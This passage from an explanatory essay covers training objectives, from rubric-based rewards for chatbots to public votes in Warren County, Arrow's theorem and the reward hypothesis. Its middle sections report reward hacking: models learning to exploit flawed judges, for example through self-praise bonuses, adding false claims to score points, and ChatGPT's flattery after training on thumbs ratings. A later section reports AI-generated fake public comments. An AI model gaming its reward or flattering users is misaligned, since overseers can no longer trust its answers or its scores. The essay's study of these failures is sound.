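The trial with users was much weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn those ratings. A good result showed that the training had worked, much as the Beijing program's high scores showed that it had learned its own formula. The testers were the only ones who judged the model by a different standard.

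This is compatible with Meehl's finding that formulas usually predict at least as well as experts. The studies he reviewed compared predictions of a known outcome, whereas the testers noticed something nobody had thought to measure, which people are better at. This isn't enough evidence to conclude that testers should always have a veto, because OpenAI doesn't report how often they feel uneasy about models that turn out well.

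The company calls its account of the cause an early assessment, and adds that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. It did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal.

OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, let volunteers try some models before release, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to block a release over behavioural problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user trials look good. This last promise is the most important, because a new test for flattery would catch only the fault OpenAI already knew about.

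### Rubrics as rewards

A computer can't check most of a chatbot's answers as it checks a proof, so developers have looked for something between a proof checker and a thumbs-up. One approach is to write a rubric, a list of criteria like a teacher's marking scheme, and have another language model judge each answer against it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model called Qwen2.5-7B this way on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 scientific ones:

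1. A stronger model reads a question and a reference answer and writes a rubric for that question, with seven or eight criteria on average. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. The small model writes 16 answers to the question.
3. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, assesses each answer. In one version it decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In the other it reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark from 1 to 10.
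4. Training makes the answers that beat the average of the 16 more likely, and the process repeats with new questions.

A checkable task is the special case of a rubric with one criterion, "the answer is correct".

One of the medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives a total of 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table applies the study's weights to two invented answers. The first recommends 150 units and explains why, but doesn't show a calculation. The second sets out the calculation neatly, calls the condition severe and recommends all 780.

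| Criterion | Weight | Safe answer | Full dose, strict judge | Full dose, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | 1.0 | – | – |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | 0.7 | – | – |
| Shows the steps, then reduces the dose | 0.7 | – | – | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | – | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Says the condition is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | – | – | 0.3 |
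| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | 0.9 | – | – |
| Share of 5.3 points | | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

Two of the criteria have two parts, and the full-dose answer meets only the first part of each. The safe answer scores higher if a strict judge gives the full-dose answer no credit on those criteria, but a lenient judge gives it full credit, and training then favours the full-dose answer, which could hurt the patient.

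### What rubrics improve

Compared with training on a judge's single overall mark for each answer, the best version of the method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The smaller gain is better evidence because the multiple-choice questions have known answers, while HealthBench also uses rubrics and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and testing.

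A further experiment helps explain the gain. Gunjal and colleagues trained the model on some HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others, varying what the judge received.

| What the judge had during training | Score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
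| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. So rubrics help, but part of their value comes from the expert knowledge in the reference. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each question. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) similarly found that, for research reports, criteria written for each question predicted people's preferences better than general criteria written by people. Its rubric writer still learned mainly from human preferences.

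In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a rubric-based judge scored 81.9 on a test of following precise instructions, while a leading reward model trained on preferences scored 64.1. This makes sense, since "use exactly three paragraphs" is easy to write down as a criterion. On the safety part of the same benchmark, the reward model scored 96.7 and the rubric-based judge 72.4. The reward model also had the higher average across three benchmarks. Its developers had trained it on preferences about safety, so the comparison partly reflects its training data.

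### Learning to please the judge

Several teams have since tested what happens when this training goes on for longer. In one study, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a cheap judge scored the answers during training, and a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much graded the model every 20 steps on separate medical questions. Both judges' scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the cheap judge's kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Gao and colleagues found the same over-optimisation curve with reward models.

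If the cheap judge had simply overrated every answer by about the same amount, one line wouldn't have risen while the other fell. The model had evidently learned to write the kind of answers that this judge overrated.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known faults in a judge to study how models find them. The judge gave a bonus for certain words, a blessing, a particular format, or the model's praise of its own answer. The model learned to exploit the fault in six of eight runs. Training with a judge that rewarded self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training with an unaltered judge raised it to 47.4.

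Models began to exploit a flaw in the reward sooner when the feature it rewarded tended to appear in good answers anyway. In the instruction-following runs, the model began to exploit the bonus for certain words around step 116 and the bonus for self-praise at about step 478. Features that often appear in good answers seem sensible to reward, so the proxies that seem safest may be the first to fail.

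*Rubric Dropout* removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step so the model can't rely on any one of them. Late in training, this raised the average score from the stronger judge from 28.2% to as much as 30.1% on medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. But the models trained without it had peaked earlier at 31.2% and 67.5%. Stopping at the peak would have worked better than continuing with the remedy, provided the developer had a judge good enough to detect the peak.

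### Will better judges close the gap?

The hopeful view is that these failures come from weak judges and will disappear as judges improve. The best evidence for and against this view is in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models with either a weak or a strong judge, then had three leading models from different companies check the results. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share that all three checkers rejected.

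With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Better judging therefore prevented most of the damage. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but far fewer. The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was giving credit when an answer met only one part of a two-part criterion, as the lenient judge did in the bicarbonate example.

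The researchers then used the three leading models to compare answers from before and after training with the strong judge. When the models were given the medical rubrics, they rated the trained model's answers higher on 85.8% of questions. When they judged overall quality without the rubrics, they rated the untrained model's answers higher on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

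These judges could apply the rubric well, so the rubric was largely at fault. About 90% of its weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. It is easy to list what a good answer should mention, but very hard to list every way an answer could be wrong or long-winded. A model can therefore gain points by adding claims, even if some are false. Gunjal and colleagues had run into the same difficulty when removing the pitfall criteria from their rubrics made no difference to the score.

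The judges without rubrics were also language models, and they might share a bias. But language models usually favour long answers when judging, so their preference for the shorter ones is fairly convincing.

Supporters of better judges can reply that rubrics will also improve. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in a rubric before training starts, and a developer could add penalties for false claims once they appear. San Francisco's officials revised their objective in much the same way. This seems the most promising approach, but it still depends on someone noticing the fault. Developers also can't choose a judge by its test score alone, because Liu and Wang (2026) found in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* that a judge that agrees more often with human preferences doesn't necessarily train a better model.

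Every judge is a proxy, and a developer can see its faults only by comparing it with another judge, which has faults of its own. But some judges are better than others, and even an imperfect second judge is useful if it makes different mistakes from the first and the model hasn't trained on its scores. Once a developer trains the model on those scores, the second judge loses much of its value, as OpenAI's thumbs ratings did.

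A judge's accuracy also has a limit. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the three leading models already agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as experts agree with one another. Any further gain in accuracy would require favoring one expert's judgment over another's.

People who had no part in the training therefore have to do some of the checking. Few studies do this, and those that do are small. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) asked evaluators to compare 30 pairs of research reports without knowing which system had written them. Its rubric-trained model won 12, tied 10 and lost 8, a difference that could easily be chance. If people preferred one system in 60% of the pairs where they had a preference, a developer would need about 200 such pairs to have a good chance of detecting it. A company that trains chatbots could afford that, but it would still have to decide whose preferences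 to count.

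## Asking residents and voters what the objective should be

A company that trains a chatbot can decide privately whose preferences to count, but a government's plan binds everyone who lives under it. Some researchers therefore propose that the people affected should set the objective by voting, and that a machine should be trained to win their votes. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind tried this on the old political question of how a group should share the money it makes together.

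### A game about sharing money

In their game, four players play ten rounds together. In every round one player, the "head", receives 10 coins, and the other three each receive the same number, between 2 and 10. Each player privately keeps some coins and pays the rest into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players.

The researchers took three rules from political philosophy. A strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share. A libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what they paid in. A liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the fraction of their own coins they paid in, so a poor player who contributes everything gets more than a rich one who contributes half. Suppose the head player has 10 coins and pays in 5, and the other three players each have 2 coins and pay in both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

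| Rule | Paid to the head | Paid to each of the others | Head's coins after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

The liberal egalitarian rule gives the poorer players the most here, but the head would have kept all 10 coins by paying in nothing. The fund would then come to only 9.6 coins, and the others would get 3.2 each instead of 5.0. So a rule that gives the richest player too little can hurt the poorer ones too. Under the strict egalitarian rule, each coin paid in returns only 0.4 coins to the player who paid it, and contributions fell over the rounds.

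### Training a rule to win votes

Reinforcement learning needs far more games than people would sit through, so Koster and colleagues built virtual voters:

1. They collected games played by people, and trained neural networks to imitate how those people contributed and voted.
2. A program set the sharing rule for these virtual players and adjusted it to win more of their votes.
3. New groups of people played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, then voted for the one they wanted to play again for money.
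4. The researchers added the new games to their data and repeated the process.

A rule's chance of being replayed equalled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their own preference.

| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on purely self-interested virtual players | 57.2% |
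| Human referees | 63.3% |

The referees were 61 former players who trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They gave too little to poorer players who had contributed generously. The learned rule was broadly liberal egalitarian, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins.

In unequal games, the rule trained on self-interested players paid mainly the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes. When real people played, the richest player soon stopped contributing, everyone earned less, and the rule lost the vote. Both programs were trained to win votes, so the difference in results came from how the voters were modeled.

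The learned rule's win over the liberal egalitarian rule was narrow, and in the most unequal games it got 47.4% of the votes, a statistical tie. The players were online workers in Britain and the United States who earned at most £8 for 20 to 30 minutes. People facing a real tax have much more at stake, and they can move away, hide income or lobby. The players also tried both rules before voting, which Boston's parents could not do with school start times.

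Majority rule is a deeper problem. If 70 of a district's 100 households own their homes and 30 rent, a program can win every owner's vote with a plan that ruins the renters. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger but think it is less acute in their game, where the disadvantaged players are the majority. They suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective, much as laws do. They present their method as a way to design policies and would leave the decision to elected representatives.

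### A million votes in Bowling Green

Warren County, Kentucky, whose main city is Bowling Green, has since asked its residents about much larger questions. The county has just under 150,000 people and expects 233,000 by 2050. Fewer than 200 people usually attend its public meetings, according to County News' *AI-powered town hall gives thousands a voice in county planning*. In February and March 2025 the county invited people to suggest ideas for its next 25 years. They did so on Polis, a website where participants submit short statements and vote on one another's. Sensemaker, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, then used a language model to sort the ideas by topic and write summaries.

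Innovation Engine's *We Asked. You answered* published the results, counting 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 votes. Participants submitted 3,940 ideas, so each person voted on about 131 ideas on average, and each idea got about 263 votes. Woodruff and Carlson reported in *How a Kentucky community is using AI*, for PBS, that more than half of the proposals had 80% agreement. One of these was redeveloping the riverfront, according to Doug Gorman, the county's elected leader, in Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?*. People also often asked for better sidewalks, grocery stores, flood protection and less traffic on Scottsville Road.

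#### Who was missing

Turnout was equal to about 5% of the county's population, some forty times the attendance at an ordinary meeting. Reports often put it at 10% because they count only the city's population, but Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050* says the county invited adults who "live, work, play or stay" in the wider region.

Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, writes that the participants closely mirrored the community. The organisers tried to achieve this by having volunteers go to soup kitchens, international grocery stores and the queue for driving licences, and bring library iPads to areas with less access to technology. But the project stored no demographic data, so nobody can use its records to check whether renters, refugees or night-shift workers took part in proportion to their numbers.

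Future residents could not take part, and today's children had no vote. The county was planning for 2050, when growth will account for more than a third of its expected population. These additional residents may need cheaper homes more than current residents do.

#### What agreement means

People can agree with an idea on Polis without giving anything up. If 80% of people agree with each of five ideas, there may still be nobody who agrees with all five, because a different fifth may object to each. The ideas may also compete for the same land or money. Support for bike lanes and trails in Bowling Green became more mixed when a project involved a large tax increase or took space from cars. So the votes, like Boston's public meetings, are better evidence of what people would like than of what they would give up for it.

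The AI summaries add another step between residents and officials. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* credits the tool with producing usable findings in minutes rather than months, and Lukensmeyer praises it for finding that people didn't want their city to become another Nashville. The results include a warning to verify the tool's conclusions before using them for decisions. Researchers are developing ways to check summaries at scale. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compares 18 language models on summarising 3,000 opinions, using a trained judge that assesses each summary from an individual's point of view. The county's summaries are easier to check because it published all the ideas and votes.

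#### From votes to a plan

About 100 volunteers in eight groups combined the results with their own discussions. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), which the county's governing body received in April 2026, lists nine priorities, starting with telling a consistent story about the area and attracting new kinds of talent. Its opening summary mentions the riverfront, a larger convention centre and a place on the Bourbon Trail, but not sidewalks or Scottsville Road. The volunteers clearly did more than add up votes, though the missing items may still appear in later, more detailed plans.

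The county had already held many planning sessions about the riverfront, and Gorman says it is now moving ahead quickly and considering an amphitheatre there. The clearest effect of the votes so far has been to strengthen a project that officials already favoured. Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026) explains that planners have also sorted the votes into the categories of a formal land-use plan. They scheduled another round of meetings and surveys for August to December and expect to finish the plan by the end of 2027. It is too early to say whether a million votes will change what gets built.

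### Comments that no resident wrote

Public consultation has also become easier to fake. Sanchez (2026), in *What the data center votes mean for public engagement*, argues that AI has made comments easier to produce and much harder to trust. In the San Francisco Bay Area, an AI software company sent at least 85 comments against a plan to phase out gas water heaters. The San Francisco Chronicle found ten people who said they had not authorised the comments sent in their names, according to Entangled Text's *AI software sent 85 fake letters opposing a California gas* (2026). Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that the group behind the campaign claimed victory when regulators recommended a delay. The delay doesn't prove the comments changed the regulators' minds.

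In a vote like Bowling Green's, 85 fake voters could raise an idea's approval from 50% to 62% if 263 real voters were evenly split and all the fake ones agreed with it. Anonymity encourages people to be frank but makes it hard to show afterwards that every voter was a different resident.

Real people who write with AI can also cause problems by submitting too much text. Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, who hears appeals from people refused environmental records, stopped accepting appeals by email, according to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026). Staff found some AI-written appeals so long that they risked missing the point. The web form has a word limit, though officials worried that the form would exclude people who struggle with technology. One official said the office hadn't yet seen many such AI-written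 appeals. A word limit seems sensible because it reduces the reading without penalising someone who used AI to write clearly.

Ballots are much harder to fake, since each voter has to register and gets one vote. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose to limit development in 40 of them. Sanchez thinks voters may also be more representative of their communities than people who speak at hearings. He cites a study of 115 California cities in which the speakers were older, whiter, more male and more likely to own homes than other residents.

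Organisers can also choose participants by lottery instead of relying on volunteers. PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide* describes a national successor to the Kentucky project, with about 2,500 people selected at random from every congressional district. In Fort Collins, Colorado, 20 randomly selected residents spent 30 hours considering what to do with the site of a demolished stadium, an issue on which rival groups had been deadlocked. They recommended a mixture of uses. Opponents then petitioned for a vote on a single use, and the council put both proposals on the ballot. Lukensmeyer reports that voters backed the residents' recommendation.

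Twenty people is a small sample, though. If a tenth of a city's residents hold a view, there is a 12% chance that a random group of 20 includes none of them. The ballot partly made up for this by letting everyone else judge the result.

### Why the answers do not add up to one objective

Perfectly honest answers from every resident may still not produce a single objective. Suppose a council has one vacant site and 100 residents rank three uses for it:

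| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Park | Housing | Parking |
| 35 | Housing | Parking | Park |
| 25 | Parking | Park | Housing |

The park beats housing by 65 votes to 35, housing beats parking by 75 to 25, and parking beats the park by 60 to 40. These majorities form a cycle, so whichever use the council picks, most residents would prefer a particular alternative.

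The result therefore depends on how the council counts the votes. The park wins on first choices, with 40. Housing wins a Borda count, which gives two points for each first choice and one for each second, with 110 points to the park's 105 and parking's 85. If the council holds one vote between two uses and then another between the winner and the third, the third use always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the outcome. If residents approve their top two uses, as they might on Polis, all three get majority support.

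In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow considered voting rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. He required that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too, and that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. He proved that the only rules that meet these requirements make one person a dictator, meaning that the group prefers one option to another whenever that person does.

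Housing's Borda win violates the last requirement. If the council drops parking, which came last, the park beats housing by 65 to 35 among the same residents. A developer who wanted housing could therefore gain by keeping parking on the list, even though parking could not win.

Voting can still be useful despite Arrow's theorem. Majority votes don't cycle when residents disagree only about the amount of one thing and everyone prefers amounts closer to their own favourite. If three councillors want to spend $2 million, $3 million and $6 million on buses, $3 million beats any other amount in a majority vote. People can also report how strongly they feel, which rankings leave out. The 35 residents who put housing first may be desperate for homes, while the others only mildly prefer a park. But someone has to decide how to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's, as Boston did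 when it rescaled parents' scores.

#### How a reward model counts votes

The same difficulty affects the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove that when people disagree for reasons the data doesn't record, standard training on their choices acts like a voting rule called the Borda count. Developers may never have chosen this rule or noticed that they were using one.

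Suppose a developer shows the 100 residents every pair of uses equally often. Housing wins 55% of its comparisons on average, the park 52.5% and parking 42.5%, the same order as the Borda points. A standard reward model fitted to these choices predicts that about 52% of residents prefer housing to the park, but only 35% do. Collecting more answers from the same population wouldn't correct this, because the model has to place all three options on one scale, and no single scale can match all three majorities.

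The ranking also depends on which questions the developer asks most often. If most were about housing and the park, the model would rank the park higher. A Borda count is defensible because it considers whole rankings and here picks the use that the fewest people put last, but a city should choose it openly. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that models predict a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. A wide range would show the developer that people disagree, which an average can hide.

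### Can one number express any goal?

A single person's goals raise a similar question. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be understood as maximising the expected total of one number received over time. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Sutton and colleagues went further and argued that maximising reward in a rich enough environment could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence.

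Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that agents often have to balance several objectives, and that keeping a separate score for each is safer and more flexible. One number can combine many scores by any formula, but somebody has to choose the formula before training, and people often change their priorities when they see the results.

There are also goals that an ordinary reward cannot express. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. Suppose a program sets the direction of a one-way street block by block. The council will accept north on both blocks or south on both, but not a mixture. If the reward adds up a score for each block, and both acceptable plans earn the maximum total, both mixed plans must earn it too. The developers can fix this by including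 the first block's direction in the situation when the program chooses the second, but only if they realise it matters.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), by the computer scientist Michael Bowling and colleagues, sets out when a suitable reward exists. A person's preferences have to meet five conditions, and each condition rules out some goals that people might reasonably hold:

| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
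|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two prospects can be compared | A council cannot say whether 50 homes are worth the loss of a graveyard |
| Transitivity | Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C | The majorities for park, housing and parking |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third one, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better | Two families need one flat equally, and a coin toss seems fairer than giving it to either |
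| Continuity | A small enough chance of a terrible outcome can be outweighed | No benefit justifies any risk of poisoning a school |
| Consistency over time | Adding the same first step to two futures cannot reverse which is better | The second block should run north only if the first does |

A reward can represent preferences if and only if they meet all five conditions, so the dispute is partly about which goals people should be allowed to have. Supporters of the reward hypothesis can make a reward fit some of the examples by describing outcomes in more detail, for instance by counting "got the flat by a fair draw" as a separate outcome. This is often reasonable, but the designer has to think of the missing detail first. The theorem also doesn't show how to find the right reward. For a city, the most serious obstacle is transitivity, because a group's votes can violate it even when each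 resident's own preferences are consistent.

### Fronts, limits and elected councils

A city that can't agree on a single score can ask a computer for a Pareto front, which doesn't require choosing weights for the measures. This works well with two or three measures, but the front grows as the city adds others. If 1,000 plans had random, unrelated scores, about 7 of them would be on the front with two measures and about 157 with five. If the council treats each resident's satisfaction as a measure, the park, the housing and the parking are all on the front, because each is somebody's first choice.

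Constraints often narrow the options more. People who disagree about how much a park is worth may still agree that every home should be near one. A council could require at least 150 homes and a park within 500 metres of each, then ask for the cheapest plan. Limits can also protect a minority when a program optimises for votes, because a plan that breaks a rule protecting renters is rejected however many homeowners support it. But somebody has to set each limit, and a program that minimises cost will usually do no more than the limits require. If the limits are too strict, no plan will satisfy them all, though the council will learn that its demands conflict. Interactive optimisation, which San Francisco used for its school schedules, lets officials then revise the limits.

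A limit can also determine when to ask the public. Voters in Grove City, Ohio, approved a rule requiring a public vote on large projects, with thresholds of 50 acres, 20 megawatts and 500,000 gallons of water a day. But Sanchez warns that a yes-or-no vote is a poor way to settle noise limits, water sources or community benefits. Those need negotiation, which elected bodies can do.

Arrow's theorem also applies to elected bodies. A council divided like the 100 residents could choose any of the three uses, depending on the order of its votes. But councillors can look for a fourth option, such as flats beside a smaller park, and can compensate the people who lose. Unlike a formula, they also have to defend their choice in public and can reverse it later. They may serve the loudest residents or the best-connected developers, which is a good reason to give them broader evidence of what people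 want.

Bowling Green's dispute over data centres shows how this works. In June 2026 its commissioners rejected a six-month moratorium by three votes to two (Autry, 2026, *Bowling Green leaders consider data center regulations, reject moratorium*). About two weeks later, while protesters chanted outside, they unanimously approved rules that mainly limit the centres' land and water use (Alcaraz-Monje and Baumgardner, 2026, *Bowling Green commissioners approve restrictions on data centers*). *Data center concerns sparked major wins for local candidates* (Heffley and Collins, 2026) describes successful campaigns by critics of the industry in three cities in the region that November, and reports that officials were already considering further restrictions afterwards. The commissioners never had to state how many jobs a gallon of water was worth, and residents who disliked their decision could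 vote for someone else.
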